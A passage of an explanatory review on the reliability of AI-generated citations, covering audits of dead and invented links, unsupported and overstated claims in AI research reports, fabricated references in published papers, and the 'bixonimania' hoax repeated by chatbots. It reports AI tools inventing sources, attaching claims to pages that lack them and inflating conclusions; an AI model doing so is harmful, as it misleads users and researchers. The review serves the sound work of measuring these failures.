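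| Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrasing medical sentences, 5 rounds ("intact" means no surer than the original) | 80% | 33% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B relaying facts in prose, with an instruction to keep every detail, 6 rounds | 96% | 79% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B relaying facts in a fixed set of labelled fields, 6 rounds | 80% | 26% | 75% |

The model works well only for the second row, where the task was much the same in each round. In the third row, most of Qwen's losses came when it first sorted the prose into fields, and copying the completed fields was easier. Claude's loss rate fell from 20% in the first round to an average of about 7% of the remaining sentences in each later round. Some sentences probably lose their hedges right away, while the rest are more resistant. In chains like these, checking the first summary against its source would catch more errors than checking any later one.

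*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had damaged an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 rounds of edits. The damage came from occasional severe errors, although a steady loss of 1.4% per round would produce the same total. An average rate therefore hides the risk that a document will come through many rounds unharmed and then lose a great deal in one.

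Models rarely correct earlier mistakes in later rounds. Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one after the third round of the Qwen relays, and the wrong name was still there three rounds later in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. The model would have needed the original to correct the mistake, because nothing in the brief showed that the name was wrong.

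## Audits of the citations that AI research tools produce

Auditors ask a working tool questions, follow the links in its answers, and check whether each page exists, supports the sentence that cites it, and is a suitable source. In the experiments described so far, researchers instead chose which pages a model saw or which sentence it rewrote.

### Dead links and invented links

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) examined links from ten AI systems that had answered the same 100 research questions. When a link didn't open, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, which keeps old copies of web pages. A copy showed that the page had once existed, so they called the link stale. If there was no copy, they concluded that the system had probably made up the address. The table shows five of the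 ten systems.

| System | Links per question | Dead links | Invented links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 6 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 41 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 4 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 113 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Across all ten, 5% to 18% of links were dead, and 3% to 13% were invented. Rao and colleagues call the second range a lower bound, but it could also be too high, because a real page that vanished before the archive saved it counts as invented.

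They also conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than simpler search tools, at 10.7% compared with 4.8%. However, this conclusion depends on one product, Gemini, which supplied 73% of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented fewer links than six of the eight search tools did.

These systems date from 2024 and 2025, and some newer ones do much better. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found one failure in 2,159 checks of links from GPT-5.4. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that 2% to 5% of citations from eight models led to unreachable pages, compared with about 15% from two Google models. One of the two, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a 6% failure rate in *Cited but Not Verified*. Google's software supplies redirect addresses that the auditors had to resolve first, which may explain some of the difference.

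Dead links are also fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models from 2025 a short program for testing links, and the share of dead links in their answers fell from 5–16% to less than 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the program but kept proposing links already flagged as dead.

A real reference can still be irrelevant to the survey that cites it. *BizSage* (2026), which introduces a research agent of that name, reports a check of the references in 20 literature surveys from each of several agents. One agent, InternAgent-1.5, invented only five references, but about 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields. BizSage invented none, though its own developers ran the comparison.

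### Whether the page supports the sentence

Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write reports using web search, then used software to pair each sentence with the pages it cited. A language model judged whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows six of the 14 models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
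|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 39% to 77%. A link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the sentence citing it is accurate. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored lower than the earlier versions in the table.

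The support rates may be too harsh. The judge failed sentences it was uncertain about, as well as those that the page contradicted or that stated a fact the page lacked. The software applied a footnote at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that had no footnote, including any in which the model was drawing its own conclusions. The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper mentions. The share of questions for which each model produced a usable report always matches a whole number out of 30, and several of those shares would be impossible with 130. The authors all work for the consultancy PwC and were testing a checking framework they had built.

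Other audits give quite different numbers. In *DeepTRACE* (2026), Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found citation accuracy of 40% to 80%, depending on the system. Rao and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation that found 78% to 94% on DeepResearch Bench, a set of research questions. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same set, so differences in how auditors define support probably explain much of the gap.

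The error rate in a citation audit depends on whether the auditors count whole answers or individual statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes an audit in which Wu and colleagues found that 50% to 90% of the medical answers from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

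Seo and colleagues ran the largest of these audits. In March and April 2026, they gave ten models with web search 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They then used a small model, GPT-4o mini, to judge each of the 761,495 citations that they could compare with the text of the cited page.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share | Counted as a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
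| Supported | The page makes the claim | 61.2% | No |
| Amplified | The page makes a weaker or narrower claim | 7.1% | No |
| Contradicted | The page argues the opposite | 1.1% | No |
| Misattributed | The page has related material, but not in support of this claim | 6.1% | Yes |
| Fabricated | The claim is not on the page | 24.5% | Yes |

According to the abstract, 30.6% of citations distort their sources, which is the sum of the last two rows. "Distort" is slightly inaccurate, because most of these citations attach a claim to a page that doesn't contain it, rather than misstate what the page says. Amplification, the kind of distortion most relevant to laundering, counts as a pass. Counting amplified and contradicted citations as failures too would raise the rate to 38.8%.

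A "fabricated" claim can also be true. Grok 4.1 Fast correctly described the layers of an image-recognition network but cited a tutorial that didn't mention them. In another case, GPT-5 cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for the statement that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 had not died. Seo and colleagues present this as a fabricated claim because the percentage isn't on the page. But the judge had penalised a correct calculation, since the page gives 921,000 deaths among 146.6 million infections, which works out at 99.4% surviving.

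Seo and colleagues' rate of 30.6% covers roughly what Baethge and Jergas called major errors, which they found in 8.0% of quotations in medical journals. AI tools therefore look considerably worse than human authors, but the comparison is rough because the 8.0% comes from journal articles checked by people and the 30.6% from web answers checked by a small model. Rates also vary widely among the AI models tested, from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for GPT-5 mini.

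### Searching more and supporting less

Onweller and colleagues tested whether an agent that does more research cites more accurately. They varied the limit on two models' tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. The table shows how often the cited page supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
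| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper reports an average drop in accuracy of about 42%, but this figure is in percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 62 points, or 79% of its initial accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22 points, or 28%. Claude's decline was gradual, while GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, only 9 between 10 and 100, and about 20 more at the end. At every setting, at least 92% of the links worked and at least 92% of the pages were relevant, so checking only links and relevance would have missed the decline.

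Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, but their test can't separate that from other explanations. After two searches, a model may report little beyond what a page plainly states, whereas after 150 it can attempt broader claims. The scoring also penalises synthesis, because the software checked a sentence against each cited page separately, so a sentence that correctly combined facts from three pages could fail three times. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because they tested only two models and gave no margins of error.

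There is better evidence that tools make mistakes when they combine sources. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source research systems in which several agents pass text to one another. They compared sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received, so that they wouldn't attribute an earlier agent's mistake to a later one.

Agents that wrote research notes from several pages made mistakes in 47% to 71% of sentences, compared with 1% to 15% for agents that extracted or summarised text from a single page. The ability of the underlying model doesn't explain the gap. In a system called MS-Agent, the stronger GPT-5 mini wrote the report's chapters with a mistake rate of 61.6%, while GPT-5 nano summarised single pages with a rate of 0.9%.

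Many of these mistakes were missing or incomplete footnotes rather than false claims. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 85% of the errors in finished reports came from the agent that assembled them, but only about 31% of that agent's errors were claims that its material didn't support. When Hirsch and colleagues passed on the original snippets instead of notes and told the final agent not to use uncited information, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by about 5 percentage points.

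### What kinds of page the tools cite

Seo and colleagues also sorted the cited pages by publisher. Blogs and social media accounted for 29.2% of citations, companies for 21.1%, official institutions for 17.5%, wikis and forums for 13.5%, news outlets for 9.9% and research papers (excluding preprints) for 8.8%.

The mix of sources partly reflects the questions, because Seo and colleagues chose communities where companies have a commercial interest in the answers. It also leaves out the 36.8% of citations whose pages they couldn't retrieve. Forums and blogs often blocked their software, and it couldn't read PDFs, a common format for papers and official reports. They describe their failure rates as lower bounds, but the missing PDFs would make the tools' choice of sources look worse than it was.

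To judge whether a source was suitable, the researchers scored every combination of ten subjects and six types of publisher from 1 to 5, and counted a citation with a score of 1 or 2 as unsuitable. Ten people with relevant expertise rated the combinations for each subject, and their consensus always differed from the researchers' score by less than two points. The table shows four of the ten subjects.

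| Subject | Official | Research | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Code and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

By this standard, 27.1% of citations were unsuitable. The rate was 38.3% in medicine, law and finance and 21.1% elsewhere, but much of that gap comes from the scoring. Everyday life and two other subjects have no score below 3, so no citation on those subjects can count as unsuitable. Without those three subjects, the rate outside medicine, law and finance rises to 31%.

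A second set of scores compares a page's purpose with what the user wants. For example, a promotional page scores 1 as the source of a simple fact but 3 when the user wants to compare products. Only 5.1% of citations failed this test.

The suitability scores can reward laundering, as can any rule based on where a claim appeared. In Acme's chain, the trade blog would score 2 and fail if one person wrote it, whether the judge classified the page as finance or technology. The consultancy's white paper would score 3 and pass, although it added no evidence.

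*SourceBench* (Jin and colleagues, 2026) scores cited pages with a single rubric. Seo and colleagues point out that this doesn't allow for a forum being a good source on programming but a poor one on medicine. Jin and colleagues also have ties to a search vendor that they rank, so their ranking needs independent confirmation.

In their abstract, Seo and colleagues report that up to 96% of users meet at least one citation that fails any of the three tests, but in the text they say up to 90%. Their detailed results support the 96% figure, and 90% isn't the maximum for anything they report. The share of answers with such a citation ranged from 71.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96.1% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast, with a simple average of 88% across the ten models. These are shares of answers, not users, and some of the failures are mild, such as citing a blog about physics.

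### Faithful citations of poor sources

The models that represented their sources most accurately tended to choose less suitable ones.

| Provider | Unsupported citations | Unsuitable sources |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9% | 31.3% |
| Perplexity | 28.2% | 30.5% |
| Google | 31.9% | 31.4% |
| xAI | 41.6% | 24.7% |
| OpenAI | 43.8% | 11.7% |

GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions and 5.3% from blogs and social media, compared with 12.8% and 31.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. When someone asked why they should avoid exercise after giving blood, Claude Haiku accurately repeated a fitness app blog's warning about dizziness and bruising.

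Anthropic's low rate of unsupported citations may be partly an artefact of how it was measured. Seo and colleagues say they compared part of the model's answer with the cited page, but for Anthropic they list the text compared as a field called "cited_text". According to Anthropic's documentation page *web search tool*, that field holds up to 150 characters of the cited page. If the judge received this text instead of the model's answer, it would nearly always find it on the page. It is unclear from the paper which text the judge saw.

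The eight models other than the two Claude models show the same pattern, with a rank correlation of −0.90 between the two failure rates. But they come from only four companies, and the pattern mostly disappears among models from the same company. GPT-5 did better than GPT-5 mini on both measures, and Claude Haiku did slightly better than Claude Sonnet on both. Perplexity's reasoning model had far fewer unsupported citations than its standard one (18.0% compared with 34.1%), while its share of unsuitable sources was only 1.5 percentage points higher. A tool therefore doesn't have to choose worse sources to cite them more accurately.

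Seo and colleagues suspect that each provider's search system largely determines which sources its models cite. Perplexity's results fit that idea, since changing the model affected how accurately Perplexity used pages but hardly changed the kind of pages it used. Nobody outside the companies can test different models on the same search results, so the companies' training or instructions could also be responsible.

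The paper's statement that providers explain 88% to 96% of the variance in citation quality refers to differences between the ten models' averages. The choice of model explains less than 9% of the variation among individual citations, so knowing the provider doesn't help much in judging whether a particular footnote is sound.

### Whether citing more helps or hurts

Onweller and colleagues found less support as models searched more. Seo and colleagues, by contrast, found that the share of unsupported citations fell from 33.7% in answers with one to five citations to 28.2% in answers with 20 or more, although the share of unsuitable sources rose from 22.4% to 31.7%.

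The two results can both be right because the studies varied different things. A tool call is a step in the research, while a citation appears in the answer, so an agent can search 150 times and cite ten pages. Onweller and colleagues also studied long reports, whereas Seo and colleagues collected answers to single questions.

More importantly, Onweller and colleagues changed the limit for the same model, while Seo and colleagues pooled the answers of ten models and grouped them by number of citations, so their groups contain different mixtures of models. Claude Sonnet averaged 12.7 citations per answer, of which 13% were unsupported. GPT-5 averaged 5.8, of which 42% were unsupported. If answers with many citations come disproportionately from Claude Sonnet, the share of citations that are supported will appear to rise with the number of citations, even if citing more has no effect on any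 model. Seo and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could repeat the comparison for each model separately.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, did make that kind of comparison for a related problem, reports whose conclusions go beyond their sources. Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more (a correlation of 0.37, just short of statistical significance). Among reports by the same system, the correlation was only 0.03. Differences between systems can therefore make it look as if citing more documents leads to more overstatement.

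Despite its scoring, Onweller and colleagues' experiment is better evidence than the pooled averages on the narrower question of what happens when one agent searches more. But it doesn't show that a user should prefer an answer with fewer citations.

### Conclusions stronger than their sources

Singha Roy and colleagues' October 2026 audit also covers the newest systems. They checked only a report's main conclusions, since a conclusion can be too strong even when every detail behind it is accurate. One agent searched all the cited documents for evidence supporting a conclusion, and another searched for exceptions and counter-evidence. A judge model then rated how far the conclusion went beyond that evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5. The table shows the results on ResearcherBench, a set of research questions.

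| System | Materially overstated (3 or more) | Severely overstated (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open source) | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open source) | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

Some of the overstatements come from combining findings. One report concluded that three techniques for making a model run faster would together prevent delays even in very large models. Its sources showed that each technique could help in some settings, but no source had tested all three together. A reader who checks the footnotes one by one could easily miss this kind of error.

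Scores in the middle of the scale are a matter of judgement. When the judge gave a conclusion 3 or more, a human rater agreed in 62% of cases, so the rates of severe overstatement are probably more meaningful. The method can also be strict. It marked down a recommendation for one approach partly because the cited documents also contained evidence that other approaches worked.

The agents opened few of the pages they cited. On ResearcherBench, GPT Luna opened 19% of them and otherwise relied on search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, but Anthropic's search tool returns some encrypted page content with each result, so Claude may have seen content from pages it didn't open. Each model opened none of the cited pages in about two-thirds of its reports.

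Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the documents they had cited and turned off web search. In some runs, the researchers also told the models to match the strength of their claims to the evidence. The table shows what share of the conclusions on 61 of the questions were materially overstated.

| Condition | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report with web search | 29% | 61% |
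| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The instructions worked much better when the model had the whole document, probably because the excerpts lacked the qualifications it needed. This result also counts against a simple version of the information-overload explanation, because the models overstated less even though they had far more text to read than for their original reports.

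## Audits of the published literature

A wrong citation in an AI tool's answer can mislead later writers only if someone publishes it. To find out how often that happens, auditors look up each work in the reference lists of published papers. This can show that a work doesn't exist, but not whether a real work supports the sentence that cites it.

### Estimating how many references are fabricated

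The largest audit so far is *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. They looked up each title in two databases of academic work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1%. A language model then removed references to websites and other non-academic material and repaired garbled titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They searched for those in Google Scholar.

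A reference that fails all these searches may still be real. No database may cover the regional journal it appeared in, or the software could have misread its title. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't label any single reference as fabricated. The share of unmatched references had been fairly stable until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so they treated that share as the normal error rate and counted only the excess above it. If 1% of references were unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% afterward, the estimate would be 0.4%.

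The table shows their estimates for August 2025. The last two columns show how much the share of papers with a few or many unmatched references rose over the study period.

| Archive | Contents | Fabricated references | Papers with up to 10% unmatched | Papers with 50% or more unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | +3.6 points | +0.1 points |
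| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | +1.5 points | +0.2 points |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | +7.4 points | +2.0 points |
| PubMed Central | Journal articles, mainly in medicine and biology | 0.27% | +1.4 points | +0.02 points |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers in these archives gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. Their data ended in August, so they projected the remaining months by assuming that the trend continued. PubMed Central accounts for 64% of the August total, but they checked only a tenth of its papers and apparently scaled up the result.

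Most of the affected papers contain only a few fabricated references among many real ones, so a small group of authors submitting papers full of invented sources can't explain most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues think it more likely that authors ask an AI tool for references, get a mixture of real and invented ones, and don't check them all. SSRN does, however, have noticeably more papers full of invented sources than the other archives.

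Both the timing and a comparison of fields on arXiv point to AI. Fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44). But this kind of evidence can't show that a language model produced any particular reference, as Badalova and Mayr (2026) note in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*.

Fabricated references can also look more respectable than real ones. When a fabricated reference in an arXiv paper named real researchers, they had published 68.8% more papers than the researchers named in comparable real references.

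### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's moderators turn away some manuscripts before they appear online. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 of these and found that 2.2% of their references were fabricated by August 2025, a much higher rate than in accepted papers. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references that authors submitted to arXiv ended up on the site. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected many of these manuscripts for other faults.

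Zhao and colleagues checked the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. They found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there after peer review, editing and author revisions.

Journals may miss fewer than 85% of the fabricated references they receive, because the sample contains only preprints that a journal later published and leaves out manuscripts that every journal rejected. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*, quote an editor who rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references. They also quote the head of Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software, who says the software flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. Journals may therefore reject many of the worst manuscripts but rarely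 correct the references in those they accept.

A journal's impact is a poor guide to whether its references exist, except at the extremes. In PubMed Central, the 10% of journals with the lowest impact had a markedly higher rate of fabricated references than the rest, and the top 10% had a markedly lower one. Among the middle 80%, the rate varied between 0.11% and 0.24% with no clear trend.

### Database entries with no paper behind them

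Google Scholar can list a work solely because other papers cite it. The entry has a title and authors but no text. Such entries are useful for old books and obscure reports, but a fabricated reference can get one in the same way.

Zhao and colleagues found that, since 2024, papers have increasingly cited works that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar as references in other papers. The increase was steep in all four archives. This is the most direct evidence of a loop like the one Tay described, in which readers take a fabricated reference in one paper as proof that the work exists.

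*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a Google Scholar entry for a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly presented at a leading conference on language technology in 2024. Sakai and colleagues found no such paper in the conference's proceedings or anywhere else, but at least two other papers cited it. An author who looked it up would have found the Google Scholar entry and could have copied the reference from there. In a survey described in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 72.6% of researchers said they mostly used Google Scholar's "Cite" button to prepare references.

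The increase doesn't prove that authors are copying from the database, because two people could get the same invented title from the same chatbot, or one group could reuse its own reference list. Xu and colleagues found firmer evidence of copying among references to real works. Sixteen papers cited a study of image recognition under the same wrong title. The title matches the text that the "cite" button gives on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference submissions. Those authors may each have used the button rather than copied from one another, but in another case Xu and colleagues traced an error from one paper into later ones.

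These entries also make future audits harder. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar consistently showed the same title in several papers, so their audit is most likely to miss the fabricated references that have been repeated most often.

Google Scholar has also listed papers written at least partly by chatbots. An early study, *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* (Haider, Söderström and colleagues, 2024), found 139 papers that contained at least one of two stock phrases from ChatGPT's replies and did not disclose the use of AI. Nineteen were in journals covered by the main academic indexes. The search could not find papers whose authors had deleted these phrases. The 20 papers on health appeared at 46 web addresses, so a journal that retracted one would have left other copies online.

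### Why two audits of medical papers disagree

A second large audit produced a far lower number. *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of the 2.5 million papers added to PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and February 2026. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

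Both audits covered PubMed Central, but their rates of fabricated references there differ by a factor of 27. Topaz and colleagues found about 0.5 per 100 papers in late 2025. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references were fabricated, which is 14 per 100 papers at about 51 references per paper.

The main reason is probably that the teams checked different references. Topaz and colleagues used the identifier that PubMed gives to every paper it lists. They looked up the paper with that identifier and compared its title with the one in the reference. This left out the 23% of references without an identifier, which they describe as mostly websites, books and reports. But an invented paper has no PubMed identifier of its own, so the audit could catch one only if the reference carried a real paper's identifier. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers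 in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* suggests that publishers' software often adds one by mistake.

Topaz and colleagues also judged each suspicious reference separately and set aside doubtful ones, such as a shortened version of a real title. Three reviewers checked 500 of the results and estimated that 91% of the references the system called fabricated really were, but nobody measured how many fabricated references it missed.

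Zhao and colleagues' method has the opposite weakness. Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would raise their estimate, including AI tools that reword the titles of real papers. False alarms are common in this work. When Xu and colleagues checked 2,530 references that their software had flagged, 51.4% were real academic works, 19.4% were non-academic sources and only 29.2% were invalid.

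Matching by title can also miss fabrications. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) identified 30 fabricated references in research on computing education. Of these, 17 combined a real title with at least some false authors, so Zhao and colleagues would have counted them as real.

Naddaf and Quill's own count falls between the two. Working with Grounded AI, *Nature*'s news team screened about 4,000 publications from 2025 and checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. At least 65 of those, or 1.6% of the whole sample, cited a work that didn't seem to exist. If the same rate held everywhere, about 110,000 publications would be affected. The rate is more than seven times what Topaz and colleagues found for 2025, although this sample covered all subjects, not just medicine. It is also a minimum, because the team didn't check the less suspicious papers by hand.

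The higher estimate also has a problem. If PubMed Central papers contained 14 fabricated references per 100 papers, and most affected papers had only one or two, the share of papers with a few unmatched references should have risen by much more than 1.4 percentage points. The two figures may cover different periods, though. The true rate for medicine is probably between the two audits' estimates.

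Smaller audits in computing found the same upward trend. Sakai and colleagues found fabricated references in 20 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and in 275 papers in 2025, or 2.6% of that year's papers. Denny and colleagues found three fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of the main computing-education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in an average of 0.89% of papers on AI and computer security from 2020 to 2024, and in 1.61% in 2025. The 2020 to 2024 figure shows that untraceable references were appearing before chatbots became popular.

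Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the medical papers by the time of the audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. The university, where one of Topaz's co-authors works, also says that other articles have cited some of the fabricated references and that some appear in systematic reviews. That would be direct evidence that later work repeats the error, but the university doesn't say how many references are involved.

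Retraction Watch reports that review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers. Many authors rely on reviews instead of reading the original studies, as Greenberg found in research on muscle disease, so an error in a review can reach more of them.

### Retracted papers that stay in circulation

In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) looked for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022 in peS2o, a public collection of academic texts for training language models. About 12,200, roughly a third, were in the collection. For 79% of a sample of 145 papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

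An AI model did nearly all the reading for this study, and Gracia co-founded a company that is developing the measurement method. The matches failed their first accuracy check, with 25 of 30 correct, but a larger check found 145 of 150 correct, and Gracia adjusted the total accordingly. Not every paper in the collection is false. Journals gave errors or unreliable results as a reason for 27% of the retractions, but they gave duplicate publication for 10% and plagiarism for 11%, and a plagiarised result can be correct.

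Researchers also keep citing retracted papers. In a separate random sample of 397, Gracia found that 53% had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median was one late citation per paper, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210 total. Some authors may have cited a paper to discuss its retraction. Of the 24 late citations Gracia examined, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the paper's results, but this part of the study also failed its accuracy check. These figures don't show that AI has made the problem worse, because researchers were citing retracted papers long before chatbots.

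A model could do less harm with a retracted paper if it knew about the retraction. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. The models had no web access, but the journals had retracted every paper at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

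| Model | Papers it recognised as retracted |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 12% |

The models wrongly called a paper retracted in only about 0.1% of their usable answers about other articles. They tended to identify the same retracted papers, so they had evidently learnt something about those papers in training. But they often gave the wrong reason for the retraction.

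The results may underestimate the models' ability to identify retracted papers, because the prompt called for answers based on the title and abstract. Several models correctly answered that the text didn't mention a retraction. A model with web access could look up a paper's status, but it wouldn't necessarily do so.

Another of Gracia's tests suggests that models can use this information when they have it. Five models were given an original passage of EU law with its official correction and had to choose which one applied. They chose the correction 53% of the time, close to chance. When each passage was dated and labeled as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose the correction at least 99% of the time. But the label practically gave the answer, and the test used laws instead of scientific papers, so a retraction notice might not work as well in practice, as Elicit's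 summary in MSK Library's example suggests.

### Real works cited for claims they don't support

Some fabricated references matter little to the papers that contain them. Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two such references, and that many of these were probably honest mistakes. In one dental paper that Naddaf and Quill describe, a chatbot had garbled a reference to a real preprint. The journal corrected the reference, and one of the paper's authors said the mistake hadn't affected the conclusions. However, one paper in Topaz and colleagues' audit had 18 apparently fabricated references out of 30.

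A real work cited for something it doesn't say can do more damage than a fabricated reference, because a reader who looks it up will find that it exists. None of these audits counts such citations. Zhao and colleagues consider them more common than fabricated references, and the research-ethics specialist Mohammad Hosseini told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are the "bigger and more important problem".

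Before AI, Baethge and Jergas found major errors in 8.0% of quotations in medical journals, about 30 times the rate of fabricated references that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central. If AI tools raised the quotation error rate from 8% to 9%, the added errors would outnumber the estimated fabricated references by more than three to one, and audits for fabricated references would not detect any of them.

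AI tools also seem to influence which real works authors cite. Zhao and colleagues compared the real references in papers that contained fabricated ones with the references in similar papers. Those in the first group were more often to work by productive, frequently cited researchers, and the fabricated references showed the same pattern. Some authors presumably took real references from the AI tool that had produced the fabricated ones, and may not have read them. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 13 of 75 researchers who used AI admitted citing AI-suggested papers without reading them.

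## Cases traced from source to citation

Audits of reference lists count errors but don't show how a false claim spreads. That requires tracing one claim from document to document, as Greenberg did with a claim about beta amyloid. Few people have done this for claims that AI tools repeated, and even in the best-known cases, it is often unclear whether a person or a machine copied the claim from one document to the next.

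### A disease that doesn't exist

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up bixonimania, a disorder that supposedly causes sore eyes and dark eyelids after too much blue light from screens. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted to show her students how information gets into language models. The disease has no patients and no data, so any support it gained came only from repetition.

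Her team published two blog posts in March 2024 and two fake papers on a preprint server in April and May. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* lists some of the clues they left. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one of the papers states that it is entirely made up.

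Chatbots were repeating the claim by April. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. Some users had asked about the disease by name, but others had only described symptoms. Osmanovic Thunström says that in her early tests the chatbots suggested the disease only after ruling out more common conditions.

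AI's part in this link is therefore documented, but not how the chatbots found the claim. Osmanovic Thunström had designed the hoax to get into Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that companies use to train models. But companies usually take months to train and release a model, so answers that appeared within weeks more likely came from a web search. The first fake paper went online on 26 April, so some of those answers may have been based only on the blog posts.

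The chatbots also left out the jokes and added a prevalence figure. Nurse.org's *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that the AI search engine Perplexity told a user that 90,000 people worldwide had the disease. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* reports that ChatGPT gave the figure as one person in 90,000. One in 90,000 of the world's roughly 8.1 billion people happens to be about 90,000 people, so the two versions appear to confirm each other. Neither article explains where the number came from.

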